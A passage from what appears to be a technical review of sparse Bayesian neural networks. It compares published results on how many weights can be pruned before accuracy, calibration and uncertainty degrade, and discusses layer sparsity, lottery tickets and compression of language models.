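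The same thing happens to masks when two inputs carry identical information. If each input were included independently with probability one half, a quarter of the draws would drop both, and those networks would predict badly. The optimiser does better by setting one probability to 1 and the other to 0, which loses only 0.69 log units. The inclusion probabilities then look certain even though the data don't favour either input, and the starting weights may determine which one survives.

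Underestimated spreads can also make a method prune too little. In Bayesian model reduction, removing a weight with mean 0.15 and spread 0.1 raises the log evidence by 1.2, so the weight should be removed. If the fit underestimates the spread as 0.05, removal appears to lower the log evidence by 1.5, and the method keeps the weight.

More flexible variational families reduce the problem but require more computation. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues multiply the means of all the weights from one input by a shared random factor, which links those weights. In a simulated logistic regression with highly correlated inputs, this selected the right variables more reliably than treating the weights as independent. Their method still treats whether each weight is included as independent of the others, while Hubin and Storvik also allow dependence between these inclusions.

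The usual families also describe only one mode, the neighbourhood of a single solution. Jantre, Madireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Bayesian Neural Subnetwork Ensembles*, collect several solutions from one run. After a first phase with a large learning rate, they repeatedly shift the means by a multiple of the fitted spreads and train again, with the mask either fixed or still changing. The final prediction weights all solutions equally, whatever their posterior probability, so they form an ensemble of approximations rather than a set of posterior draws. A sampler such as that of Arnstad and colleagues would in principle weight each mode by its posterior probability, but in practice its chains did not move between modes.

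Pruning too much is the other well-known failure. Under the log-uniform prior, a unit with 400 incoming weights, each with a spread of 10% of its mean, incurs a penalty of nearly 1,200 log units. Early in training the unit contributes little, so the optimiser may switch it off before it has learned anything. Once its incoming weights are zero, it passes on no signal, so its outgoing weights get no gradient that could bring it back. Marković and colleagues saw a related effect with the horseshoe prior, which effectively removed two of the six feature maps in the first layer of a LeNet. Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti had to keep the prior inclusion probabilities above $10^{-50}$, because smaller values could eliminate every unit in a layer.

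The standard remedy is to multiply the divergence term by a factor that starts at zero and rises during training. If the factor never reaches 1, the fit gives the data more weight than Bayes' rule does, which is a second reason the result is overconfident. Li and colleagues found that dense variational training depends heavily on this schedule and on the starting spreads. Raising the average starting spread from 0.001 to 0.01 damaged the dense network but did not affect their sparse version.

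## How much can be removed before accuracy falls?

On CIFAR-10, recent methods can set 90% of the weights of a ResNet-18 to zero and lose between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. At 95% sparsity, the drop is about 1.4 points. Accuracy falls further on harder tasks. At 90% sparsity, networks lose 2.4 to 4.2 points on CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, and 3.0 points on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

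The table lists the published results. The Boston Housing entries are root-mean-square errors on held-out house prices, in thousands of dollars, so lower is better. All other entries are test accuracies in percent. The dense column gives the result for the unpruned network from the same paper.

| Method | Network and data | Runs | Dense | Sparsity (%) | Result at that sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
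| Sticky ZigZag, Arnstad and colleagues | 752 parameters, Boston | 5 splits | 2.88 | 67 / 86 | 2.97 / 3.07 |
| Sticky ZigZag | 5,852 parameters, Boston | 5 splits | 2.78 | 69 / 89 | 2.90 / 2.99 |
| Sticky ZigZag | Feed-forward network, MNIST | 1 | 98.36 | 98 | 97.97 |
| Sticky ZigZag | LeNet-5, MNIST | 1 | 99.12 | 92 | 99.04 |
| Latent binary network, run by Arnstad and colleagues | 752 parameters, Boston | 5 splits | 2.88 | 86 | 3.27 |
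| Latent binary network | 5,852 parameters, Boston | 5 splits | 2.78 | 88 | 3.62 |
| Adaptive sampler, Deng and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Best network | 93.90 | 30 / 50 / 70 / 90 | 94.23 / 94.27 / 93.74 / 91.68 |
| MCMC within EM, Ke and Fan | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 95.0 | 70 / 80 / 90 | 94.7 / 94.5 / 93.9 |
| MCMC within EM | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 96.3 | 90 / 95 / 99 | 95.5 / 95.3 / 94.7 |
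| MCMC within EM | ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 78.5 | 50 / 70 / 90 | 77.6 / 75.4 / 75.1 |
| MCMC within EM | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 81.7 | 70 / 80 / 90 | 78.5 / 77.7 / 77.5 |
| MCMC within EM | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3 | 76.5 | 80 / 90 | 74.5 / 73.5 |
| Sparse subspace inference, Li and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 95.13 | 90 / 95 | 94.58 / 93.69 |
| Sparse subspace inference | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 78.20 | 90 / 95 | 75.81 / 73.83 |
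| Magnitude pruning, Qureshi and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 95.27 | 70 / 80 / 90 / 95 | 95.21 / 95.24 / 95.06 / 93.86 |

### Small networks with exact zeros

Arnstad and colleagues ran their sticky samplers on Boston Housing with prior inclusion probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. At 0.1, an average draw of the small network uses about 98 of its 700 weights, and its error is 7% higher than with all of them. The medium network's error is 8% higher. They also tried inclusion probabilities from 0.01 to 0.9 on a single data split. The small network's error fell as the probability rose and levelled off at about 0.5, where the sticky samplers did roughly as well as the dense No-U-Turn sampler. The share of weights kept closely follows the prior inclusion probability on this data set, so about half the weights could be removed without a visible increase in error.

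The results vary between data sets. On data relating the composition of concrete to its strength, the small network's error rose from 5.12 to 5.64, or 10%, when 80% of its weights were zero. The medium network's error on the same data rose from 4.79 to 4.85 with 88% of its weights at zero. On two further sets, about the energy use of buildings and the resistance of yachts, errors of about 0.3 changed by at most 0.03.

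Sparsity can also improve predictions. On a simulated curve that was flat except for a sharp bump, the dense samplers followed spurious wiggles along the flat parts. The sticky samplers, with 85 to 87% of the weights at zero, lowered the test error from about 0.115 to 0.109, of which noise alone accounts for 0.1. On two other simulated curves, the dense samplers did slightly better. Each of these comparisons comes from a single run.

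On 8,000 MNIST test images, the sticky ZigZag's feed-forward network made about 31 more mistakes than an ordinarily trained one, and its LeNet-5 made about six more. Before sampling, Arnstad and colleagues pruned a MAP estimate by magnitude, choosing the largest cut that kept accuracy on 2,000 separate images within 3 points for the feed-forward network and 1 point for LeNet-5. They then refitted the remaining weights and started the chain from the refitted networks, with 91% and 89% of the weights already frozen, respectively. These runs are therefore better evidence that a sampler can keep a network very sparse than that it can find the sparse network by itself.

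Deo, Sisson and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Bayesian Neural Networks via pruned MCMC sampling*, tested the sample, prune and resample design on networks with one hidden layer. They drew 50,000 samples with a Langevin sampler that accepts or rejects each step, removed weights according to their means and spreads, and then drew another 1,000 samples of the remaining weights. They used six benchmark problems and two sets of drill cores from coral reefs, with 30 runs per data set. They report that the networks shrank by over 75%, a compression ratio of about 4, and kept their predictive performance. Accuracy is a weak test for the Great Barrier Reef cores, because that set has 2,004 samples of sand and only 680 of massive coral, so a classifier can get worse at the rarer materials with little loss of overall accuracy.

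### Image classifiers trained with stochastic gradient samplers

ResNet-20 is hard to prune because it has only about 270,000 weights. At 50% sparsity, the adaptive sampler of Deng and colleagues beat the dense network by 0.37 percentage points, but extra training may explain this. The dense accuracy is that of the pretrained network, and each pruned run started from that network and trained for another 1,000 epochs. A dense network trained for the same extra epochs would be a fairer comparison. The same sampler with fixed prior settings also beat the dense network at 50% sparsity, reaching 94.16% accuracy.

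Most of the accuracy loss occurs above 70% sparsity. Accuracy is only 0.16 points below the dense network's at 70% sparsity, and it falls another 2.06 points between 70% and 90%.

Ke and Fan tested much larger networks. WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with about 36.5 million weights, lost 1.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 99% of them were removed. They describe the loss on ResNet-18 as almost nothing, but by their own figures it was 1.1 points at 90% sparsity, or 1.6 against their dense Bayesian version, which averages 12 draws. With ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, their method beat two non-Bayesian methods from 2019 that also change the mask during training, sparse momentum and dynamic sparse reparameterization. On ImageNet at 90% sparsity, their method reached 73.5%, compared with 72.3% for sparse momentum and 72.0% for dynamic sparse reparameterization. With WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10,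 the three methods were nearly level, and dynamic sparse reparameterization was slightly ahead at 90% sparsity, with 95.8% against 95.5%.

ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell unevenly as sparsity increased. It lost 0.9 points at 50% sparsity and 3.1 at 70%, but only 0.3 more at 90%. Ke and Fan tune the thresholds that produce each sparsity level, so some of the unevenness may come from how well each setting suited the network.

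### Variational methods

Li and colleagues report a model 10 to 20 times smaller with a performance drop of under 3%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by 1.4 points when the model is 20 times smaller. On CIFAR-100, it falls by 2.4 points when the model is 10 times smaller, but by 4.4 points when it is 20 times smaller, which exceeds the 3% they report.

Li and colleagues also compared their method with earlier sparse Bayesian networks. Variational dropout reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 77% of the weights removed, and 60.0% on CIFAR-100 with 58% removed. The sampler of Kong and colleagues, which switches whole units on and off, reached 93.14% on CIFAR-10 with 96.4% removed. Li and colleagues' network was 0.6 points more accurate but kept 560,000 weights, compared with the sampler's 410,000, so it is hard to say which has the better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity on this data set.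 On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues' network was both more accurate and sparser than the sampler, with 75.81% accuracy and 90% of the weights removed, against 73.42% and 88%.

Arnstad and colleagues make the most direct comparison between sampling and variational inference, because they used the same spike-and-slab prior for both. For variational inference, they ran Hubin and Storvik's latent binary network with a prior inclusion probability of 0.3, and they compared it with sticky samplers that reached about the same sparsity. On the small Boston network, at roughly 86% sparsity, the error was 3.27 for the variational model and 3.07 for the sampler. On the medium network, at 88 to 89% sparsity, the errors were 3.62 and 2.99. The samplers also had lower errors on the other three regression sets. Tuning the variational model's noise level on validation data narrowed the gap on the medium network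 but did not close it. Storvik co-wrote both papers, so the variational baseline is unlikely to have been deliberately weak.

Under the same prior, the variational fit also removed more weights than the sticky ZigZag. With an inclusion probability of 0.3 on the small Boston network, 86% of the weights were zero in the variational network's draws, compared with 67% in the sticky ZigZag's. On the energy data the figures were 80% and 50%. The sticky ZigZag's chains for the small Boston network passed the usual convergence checks, so 67% is probably closer to the true posterior. A very sparse variational network is therefore weak evidence that the posterior is equally sparse.

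The SQS tests on language models add little to these curves, because any change in accuracy there reflects both pruning and rounding.

### Plain magnitude pruning

Bayesian methods and magnitude pruning have both improved since the 2019 comparison by Gale, Elsen and Hooker, in which magnitude pruning did better. Qureshi and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using five random seeds at each sparsity level. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points at up to 85% sparsity, by 0.21 points at 90%, and by 1.41 points at 95%. Li and colleagues' variational method, starting from a nearly identical dense baseline, lost more at 90% (0.55 points) but practically the same at 95% (1.44 points).

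At the same sparsity, the variational network takes twice the space because it also stores a spread for each weight. But it provides uncertainty estimates, which magnitude pruning of a single network does not. Whether these estimates justify the extra storage depends on how good they remain after pruning.

Magnitude pruning can remove a larger share of weights from networks that have more redundant ones. Qureshi and colleagues reached 93.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19, an older image network with about 20 million parameters, after removing 98% of its weights. They reached 98.35% at the same sparsity on a fully connected digit classifier with 266,200 parameters. Both results are from single runs.

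### How large is a modest loss?

For the regression problems, the error added by sparsity can be compared with how much the error varies when a different tenth of the data serves as the test set. On the small Boston network, the average error of the dense ZigZag has a standard error of 0.22 over five splits, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.49 between splits. The sparsest small network adds 0.19 to the error, or 0.4 standard deviations, and the sparsest medium network adds 0.5. For the small network on the concrete data, the extra error of 0.52 is about 1.6 times the standard deviation between splits.

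By this yardstick, the choice of which 51 houses to test on matters more on Boston than whether 86% of the weights are zero. The loss of accuracy could still be real, because all methods used the same five splits. An unusually hard split raises every method's error, so the difference between two methods can vary much less across splits than either error does. On both Boston networks, every sticky sampler had a higher average error than every dense one, which suggests that the loss is small but real. The differences within each split would give a clearer answer than the separate averages.

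For image classifiers, a natural unit is the accuracy lost per tenfold compression. The loss at 90% sparsity is the loss for the first tenfold. Going from 90% to 95% only doubles the compression ratio, which is 0.301 of a tenfold on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the additional loss from that step by 0.301 gives the loss for the next tenfold at the same rate. The last column gives the increase in the number of mistakes at 90% sparsity.

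| Network and data | Source | Points lost, first tenfold | Points per tenfold, 90% to 95% | Extra mistakes at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Qureshi and colleagues | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | 0.6 | 3.0 | 11% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Ke and Fan | 0.8 | 0.7 | 22% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Ke and Fan | 1.1 | – | 22% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Deng and colleagues | 2.2 | – | 36% |
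| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Li and colleagues | 2.4 | 6.6 | 11% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Ke and Fan | 3.0 | – | 13% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | Ke and Fan | 3.4 | – | 16% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | Ke and Fan | 4.2 | – | 23% |

In three of the four networks with a result at 95% sparsity, the accuracy lost per tenfold reduction in size rises steeply after the first tenfold, by a factor of about 20 for Qureshi and colleagues' ResNet-18. A result such as "10 times smaller for half a point of accuracy" is therefore a poor guide to the loss from further removal. The exception is the wide network on CIFAR-10, whose loss stays below one point per tenfold reduction up to 99% sparsity.

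Li and colleagues' sparse network lost four times as many percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, but it made 11% more mistakes than the dense network on both. The loss in points is larger on CIFAR-100 because the dense network already makes far more mistakes there.

Some of the smallest losses are too small to distinguish from chance variation. In Qureshi and colleagues' results, accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.19 points up to 90% sparsity, so a loss of 0.21 points is about the size of the seed variation. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 95%, the random choice of images also gives a standard error of about 0.2 points, which averaging over seeds does not remove. The loss of 1.41 points at 95% sparsity is much larger than both.

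### Costs that accuracy hides

A Bayesian network should also estimate its uncertainty accurately. For regression, Arnstad and colleagues report two measures of this. The negative log-likelihood is lower when the model gives a higher probability density to the true price. Coverage is the share of true prices that fall inside the model's 90% intervals, and it should be close to 90%.

| Boston network | Method | Sparsity | Negative log-likelihood | Coverage |
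|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Dense ZigZag | 0% | 2.49 | 91% |
| Small | Sticky ZigZag | 67% | 2.51 | 92% |
| Small | Sticky ZigZag | 86% | 2.55 | 92% |
| Small | Latent binary network | 86% | 2.61 | 92% |
| Medium | Dense ZigZag | 0% | 2.45 | 88% |
| Medium | Sticky ZigZag | 69% | 2.49 | 88% |
| Medium | Sticky ZigZag | 89% | 2.52 | 87% |
| Medium | Dense Boomerang | 0% | 2.55 | 82% |
| Medium | Sticky Boomerang | 87% | 2.70 | 81% |
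| Medium | Latent binary network | 88% | 2.72 | 89% |

The sticky ZigZag kept its coverage at every sparsity level. Its log-likelihood worsened by 0.06 on the small network and 0.07 on the medium one, so the predicted density at the true price was about 6 or 7% higher with the dense sampler, on a geometric average. The Boomerang's intervals were too narrow on the medium network whether or not it removed weights, because its chains stayed near their starting points, so sampling problems harmed the intervals more than sparsity did.

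A network can have good coverage and still predict poorly. For the medium network on the energy data, the latent binary network's intervals covered 96% of the test cases, but its error was 0.57, about twice the 0.27 of the No-U-Turn sampler. Its intervals must be much wider to cover that many cases with such large errors. The log-likelihood reflects this, at 0.90 against 0.04, whereas coverage alone would make the latent binary network look cautious and reliable.

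For classification, the usual score is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Here are the scores for the feed-forward network on MNIST, where the sampled networks average 500 draws:

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
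| Ordinary training | 0% | 98.36% | 0.012 | 0.085 |
| MAP estimate | 0% | 98.12% | 0.007 | 0.062 |
| Pruned MAP estimate | 91% | 98.21% | 0.007 | 0.059 |
| Dense ZigZag | 0% | 97.56% | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| Sticky ZigZag | 98% | 97.97% | 0.016 | 0.076 |

The sticky ZigZag was more accurate than its dense counterpart, but its calibration error was 2.5 times as large. The pruned MAP estimate, a single network, did better than the sticky ZigZag on all three measures, although it kept more than four times as many weights. On LeNet-5 the two had similar sparsity, 89% and 92%, and the single network was again better calibrated, with an error of 0.006 against 0.011. In these runs, averaging over sparse draws did not improve on pruning one network and refitting it. The chains had probably not converged, so a longer run could give a different result.

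Less evidence of this kind exists for larger networks. Li and colleagues averaged five draws per prediction and found that the calibration error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.004 for the dense network to 0.005 at 90% sparsity and 0.006 at 95%. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 0.0016 to 0.0018. These scores are surprisingly low for the harder task, perhaps because the score averages over classes, so only comparisons within one data set are safe. In the same comparison, the adaptive sampler of Deng and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.023 on CIFAR-10, nearly four times that of Li and colleagues' network at 95% sparsity.

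Sparsity can make a network less sensitive to noise in its inputs. When Arnstad and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the MNIST images, the sparse feed-forward network held up clearly better than the dense sampled one. Only 5% of the sparse network's weights on blank pixels were nonzero, while the dense sampler left all of them at random values from the prior. The sparse network was still less robust than the networks from ordinary training and both MAP estimates. On LeNet-5, whose filters slide over all pixel positions, the sparse and dense samplers behaved alike.

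The number of zero weights also overstates the savings in prediction. The multiplications needed, relative to one dense network, are roughly the share of weights kept times the number of draws. Qureshi and colleagues' ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity needs 5%. Li and colleagues' network at the same sparsity needs 25%, because it averages five draws. The sparse feed-forward network on MNIST keeps 2% of its weights in each of 500 draws, so it needs ten times as many multiplications as one dense network, though 50 times fewer than 500 dense draws.

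Even these figures hold only if the hardware skips every zero. Qureshi and colleagues mention efficiency only as a potential benefit "when sparse computation is used". If the sampler changes its mask, a network that is 95% sparse in every draw can still use nearly all its weights across the draws. For a weight with a 5% chance of being used in each of 500 independent draws, the chance that no draw uses it is about one in 100 billion. Deleting weights permanently therefore requires choosing a single mask, and the accuracy of that one network can differ from the accuracy of the average over draws.

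### Why the published curves are hard to compare

The table lists results from several papers for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the weights removed.

| Method | Source of the figure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Qureshi and colleagues | 95.06% |
| Sparse subspace inference | Li and colleagues | 94.58% |
| MCMC within EM | Ke and Fan | 93.9% |
| Adaptive sampler of Deng and colleagues | Li and colleagues | 91.84% |
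| Dynamic sparse reparameterization | Ke and Fan | 90.0% |
| Sparse momentum | Ke and Fan | 89.7% |

The six methods' accuracies span more than five points, several times the loss that the three leading methods report from pruning. Nobody ran all six under one training recipe, so the ranking reflects both the merits of the methods and the effort that went into each. The figure for the adaptive sampler looks particularly doubtful. Deng and colleagues reached 91.68% with 27,000 weights in a ResNet-20, while Li and colleagues report only 0.16 points more for the same method in a ResNet-18 that kept 1.2 million. A version tuned for the larger network would probably have done better.

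Comparing against accuracies taken from other papers causes a similar problem. Qureshi and colleagues report 93.13% for a VGG-style network at 97% sparsity, compared with roughly 92.0% in the original paper on SNIP, a method that prunes before training starts. Their training recipe includes colour changes, random erasing and softened labels, any of which can shift a network's accuracy with or without pruning. The comparison with their own dense network is safer because it uses the same recipe.

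The measured loss of accuracy also depends on which dense sampler is the reference. For the medium network on the energy data, the sticky ZigZag had an error of 0.36 at 87% sparsity. That is 3% higher than the dense ZigZag's error of 0.35, but 33% higher than the dense No-U-Turn sampler's 0.27. Arnstad and colleagues suspect that the ZigZag chains had not converged in this experiment. If so, the dense ZigZag is too weak a reference to measure how much sparsity reduces accuracy.

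Training budgets and tuning also differ. Ke and Fan trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, as did Qureshi and colleagues for ResNet-18, while Deng and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs after pretraining. Deng and colleagues also tuned the prior for each sparsity level and reported the best single network, which tends to make the figures optimistic. Arnstad and colleagues fixed the prior inclusion probabilities for the regression problems in advance and reported whatever sparsity resulted, so their curve should look worse than that of an equally good method tuned at each point.

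Ke and Fan remove whole channels, while the other leading methods for ResNet-18 remove individual weights. Removing whole channels is more restrictive, so it should reduce accuracy more at equal sparsity. A comparison at equal running time would suit Ke and Fan's method better.

The percentage of weights that can be removed depends on the size of the starting network. ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, so Qureshi and colleagues' version still has about 560,000 at 95% sparsity, where it reaches 93.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues' dense ResNet-20 reaches 93.90% without pruning, and it has about half as many weights as the pruned ResNet-18. Comparing the two by sparsity makes the pruned network look far more efficient, even though it is about twice the size.

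## What does the trade-off show about the network?

As a method removes more of a network's weights, accuracy usually stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then drops. The simplest explanation is that most of the weights are redundant. Which weights a network keeps may also hardly matter, as long as each layer keeps enough of them. With Bayesian methods, the sparsity may mostly reflect the prior, in which case it reveals little about the network or the task.

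### Are most of the weights redundant?

Kuhn and colleagues addressed this question in their search for Bayesian lottery tickets. They trained three classifiers on CIFAR-10 by variational inference: a ResNet, the older convolutional network VGG-11, and ViT-tiny, a small vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them through attention layers, instead of sliding filters over the image. Each run lasted 160 epochs and used ten sampled networks for every batch. Each pruning round removed 20% of the remaining weights, drawn from any layer but the last. Ten rounds leave 11% of the weights, and all twenty leave 1.2%.

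VGG-11 matched its dense accuracy at every sparsity below 90%. ViT-tiny became more accurate until half its weights were removed and declined only above 90% sparsity, except under the score that favoured weights with a large spread. The ResNet lost accuracy gradually as sparsity rose. The non-Bayesian versions of the ResNet and VGG-11 gave similar curves, so the long flat stretch in accuracy is not specific to Bayesian training.

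The size of the starting network seems to explain much of the difference. VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG-11, showed no drop even with only 1.2% of its weights left. The size of the ResNet is unclear, because the paper calls it ResNet-18 in the text and ResNet-20 in a table of running times. At the final sparsity, a ResNet-18 would have about 130,000 weights and a ResNet-20 only about 3,000, so a gradual loss would be less surprising in a ResNet-20.

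Small gaps between these curves mean little. Kuhn and colleagues record the highest test accuracy reached during each run, which slightly overstates performance, and their error bars show variation across repeated draws from one trained network, but not across training runs.

The amount that looks redundant also depends on what the method removes. In *Breaking the Compression Barrier*, Liu, Praveen and Sheng (2026) found that VGG-16's accuracy collapsed at about 98% sparsity when they removed single weights, but at about 90% when they removed whole channels. A vision transformer's accuracy collapsed at about 60% when they removed whole structures. ResNet-20's accuracy was already falling steeply at the sparsities they list, from 83.3% with about 5,200 weights to 77.6% with about 3,200.

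Liu and colleagues' own pruning method is evidence against their suggestion that the point of collapse is an intrinsic property of a network. The method prunes past the collapse, finds the layers whose outputs have changed most, and restores a few weights or channels there. At equal sparsity, this made a channel-pruned ResNet-20 nearly five points more accurate than ordinary pruning did, so some of the drop came from cutting too much in the wrong places. The damage was also local. In two neighbouring layers of a collapsed VGG-16, about 56% of the outputs had the opposite sign from those of the dense network, compared with 28% in the next layer.

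Finished language models tolerate much less. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, applied magnitude pruning to Pythia, a family of open models that share the same training data. The models' loss on mathematics and code rose steeply once more than 20% of the weights were gone. Kuhn and colleagues retrained after every cut, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. For mathematics and code, the increase in loss approximately follows

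$$\Delta L=A\left(\frac{s}{0.3}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $s$ is the sparsity, $\gamma$ is a fitted exponent for each task, and the scale $A$ depends on the model's size, the length of its training and its loss before pruning. Question answering followed no common curve, and at some sparsity levels pruning even improved it. Across twelve public models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, removing 30% of the weights changed the loss by amounts that differed by two orders of magnitude. A single percentage of redundant weights cannot describe such models, even when the pruning rule is the same.

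*Phase transitions in large language model compression* (2026), by Ma and colleagues, likens such collapses to a change of state in physics. According to *Capability-Guided Compression* (2026), the theory rests on redundancy in a model's structure, numerical precision and the algebra of its weight matrices.

A flat curve can also hide damage that the rest of the network repairs. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied sentences in which two people go to a shop and one of them gives a drink to the other. To name the recipient, the model has to retrieve a name from earlier in the sentence, and a few attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) do most of this work. The researchers switched off these heads and compared the contribution they removed, $D$, with the harm to the final answer, $H$:

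$$H=D-R-B-N.$$

- $R$ is the relief from a group of heads that normally hold the correct name's score down and do so less when there is less to hold down.
- $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other components.
- $N$ is a small correction for the network's final rescaling step.

These effects are all measured in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes the probabilities of the next word. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, when heads that contributed 0.5 logits were removed, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the output ended up slightly better than before. In the model with 12 billion parameters, removing heads that contributed 0.5 logits left the output 0.38 worse. The suppressing heads explain much of the difference between the models. They held the answer down by about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so easing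 that suppression could recover little in the large model.

Quantising or pruning the heads also gave less repair in larger models. This evidence comes from one narrow task, but it complicates the redundancy explanation in two ways. Weights can be useful even if removing them hardly changes the output, and a larger network isn't always more tolerant, although the two VGG networks might suggest otherwise.

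### Does only the number of weights in each layer matter?

Removing the same fraction of weights from every layer harms small layers more. The first layer of ResNet-20 has 432 weights, 27 for each of its 16 filters, while each of the largest layers has 36,864. If a random mask removes 95% of the weights in every layer, a filter in one of the largest layers keeps about 29 of its 576 weights. The first layer keeps about 22 weights in total, and on average about four of its 16 filters lose all their weights.

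Vadera and colleagues compared random and pruned masks for SGHMC at sparsity levels of 83%, 89% and 95%. They used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Some random masks had the same sparsity in every layer, some scattered the surviving weights over the whole network, and some copied each layer's sparsity from a pruned network but chose the individual weights at random. For every mask, they first trained the surviving weights with an optimiser, then ran SGHMC for 50 epochs of burn-in before collecting samples.

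At lower sparsity levels, ten random masks with one chain each did as well as or better than a single chain in a pruned mask on negative log-likelihood. At higher levels, the pruned mask did better. Random masks that copied the layer sparsities of a pruned network did better than those with equal sparsity in every layer.

This comparison favours the random masks. Both sides had 50 samples in total, but the ten chains started from ten separately trained networks, and averaging separately trained networks tends to improve predictions whatever their masks. Ten random masks together also use more of the network than one mask does, covering 84% of the weights at 83% sparsity and 40% at 95%. Ten chains in ten pruned masks would be the fair control, but would take much longer to produce. On CIFAR-10 at 89% sparsity, iterative pruning followed by one chain took 22,866 seconds, while one chain in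 a random mask took 2,943. Ten random chains took 24,338 seconds in total, but they can run in parallel.

Sampling makes up for some of what pruning loses. Within the same pruned mask, SGHMC always had a lower negative log-likelihood than the single network the optimiser found. Sampling in a 95% sparse mask beat the dense optimised network on CIFAR-10, but not on the other two data sets. Sparsity did not noticeably help the chains mix. On CIFAR-10, the 50 draws were worth about 40 independent ones in the dense network, 42 in the pruned masks and 38 in the random ones.

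Kuhn and colleagues studied pruned networks more systematically. They started with a winning ticket, which is a mask together with its starting weights, then changed one property at a time and retrained the network.

| Change to the winning ticket | Sparsity of each layer | Connections | Starting weights | Accuracy, ResNet and VGG-11 | Accuracy, ViT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | From pruning | From pruning | Original | Best | Best |
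| Redraw the weights | From pruning | From pruning | New | Close to the best | Far lower |
| Shuffle the mask within each layer | From pruning | Random | Original | Close, slightly lower | Far lower |
| Shuffle, with equal sparsity in every layer | Equal | Random | Original | No advantage left | Far lower |
| Shuffle across the whole network | Left to chance | Random | Original | No advantage left | Far lower |

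For the two convolutional networks, the sparsity of each layer accounts for most of the advantage of a pruned mask. The exact connections add a little, since keeping them and redrawing the weights did slightly better than shuffling the mask within layers. For the transformer, the ticket worked only when both its mask and its weights were kept. Kuhn and colleagues suspect this is because a transformer has no built-in assumptions about images and has to learn them. They trained it from scratch on 50,000 small images, whereas vision transformers usually begin with training on a much larger set, so the result may not hold for transformers in normal use.

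A further experiment casts some doubt on the importance of starting weights by showing that a good sparse network need not start from the original random ones. After each cut, Kuhn and colleagues let the remaining weights keep their trained values instead of resetting them, and restarted only the learning-rate schedule. This often did better than resetting, especially at high sparsity, though in the Bayesian ViT-tiny it did better only at high sparsity.

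The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Both found that layer sparsities matter and that a pruned mask is best when few weights remain. In the SGHMC study, which did not test a transformer, the random masks that did well were at the less sparse end of the range, and their predictions were averaged over ten chains. Kuhn and colleagues compared the accuracy of single trained networks, so averaging could not make up for a poor mask. Copying layer sparsities from a pruned network still requires the pruning run, so it only shows which information from that run was useful.

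A formula can supply the layer sparsities instead. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the Erdős–Rényi rule, under which the share of weights kept in a fully connected layer is proportional to

$$\frac{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}}},$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of units on either side of it. For the Fashion-MNIST network at 95% overall sparsity, the rule keeps 3.9% of the 156,800 weights in the first layer, 6.2% of the 40,000 in the second and 65% of the 2,000 in the last. Neither Bayesian study tried it. Its general direction agrees with what Kuhn and colleagues observed, since their pruning removed the largest share from the deeper layers, which usually have the most weights. The imbalance was even stronger in the Bayesian networks than in the ordinary ones.

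Other work suggests that the useful information may be finer than one number for each layer but coarser than the full mask. Pesce and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, found that many subnetworks learn about equally well if each unit has the same number of connections, even when the connections differ. *GroupMask* (2026) compared learned sparsities for each weight matrix with a uniform 50% in the language model LLaMA-2-7B, at 50% sparsity overall, and attributed the difference in results to the learned allocation. About half of the variation in those sparsities was between types of matrix, such as attention and feed-forward matrices, so a single figure for each block of the model would not capture it.

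Bayesian training need not repeat the search for a good mask if ordinary training can find one. Kuhn and colleagues copied the masks and weights of non-Bayesian winning tickets into Bayesian networks, using the weights as the starting means, and ran variational training once. The transplanted ResNet and VGG-11 were about as accurate as tickets from fully Bayesian pruning, and their calibration followed the same trends. The transplanted ViT-tiny performed worse than its non-Bayesian counterpart.

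Kuhn and colleagues say in one place that the method saves up to 50% of compute, and in another that it saves more than half at high sparsity. Judging by their running times, the saving is larger when the goal is one very sparse network. A Bayesian run of VGG-11 took 72 minutes and an ordinary run 13, so doing the twenty pruning rounds without Bayesian training saves more than three quarters of the time. The saving is similar for ViT-tiny and about 60% for the ResNet.

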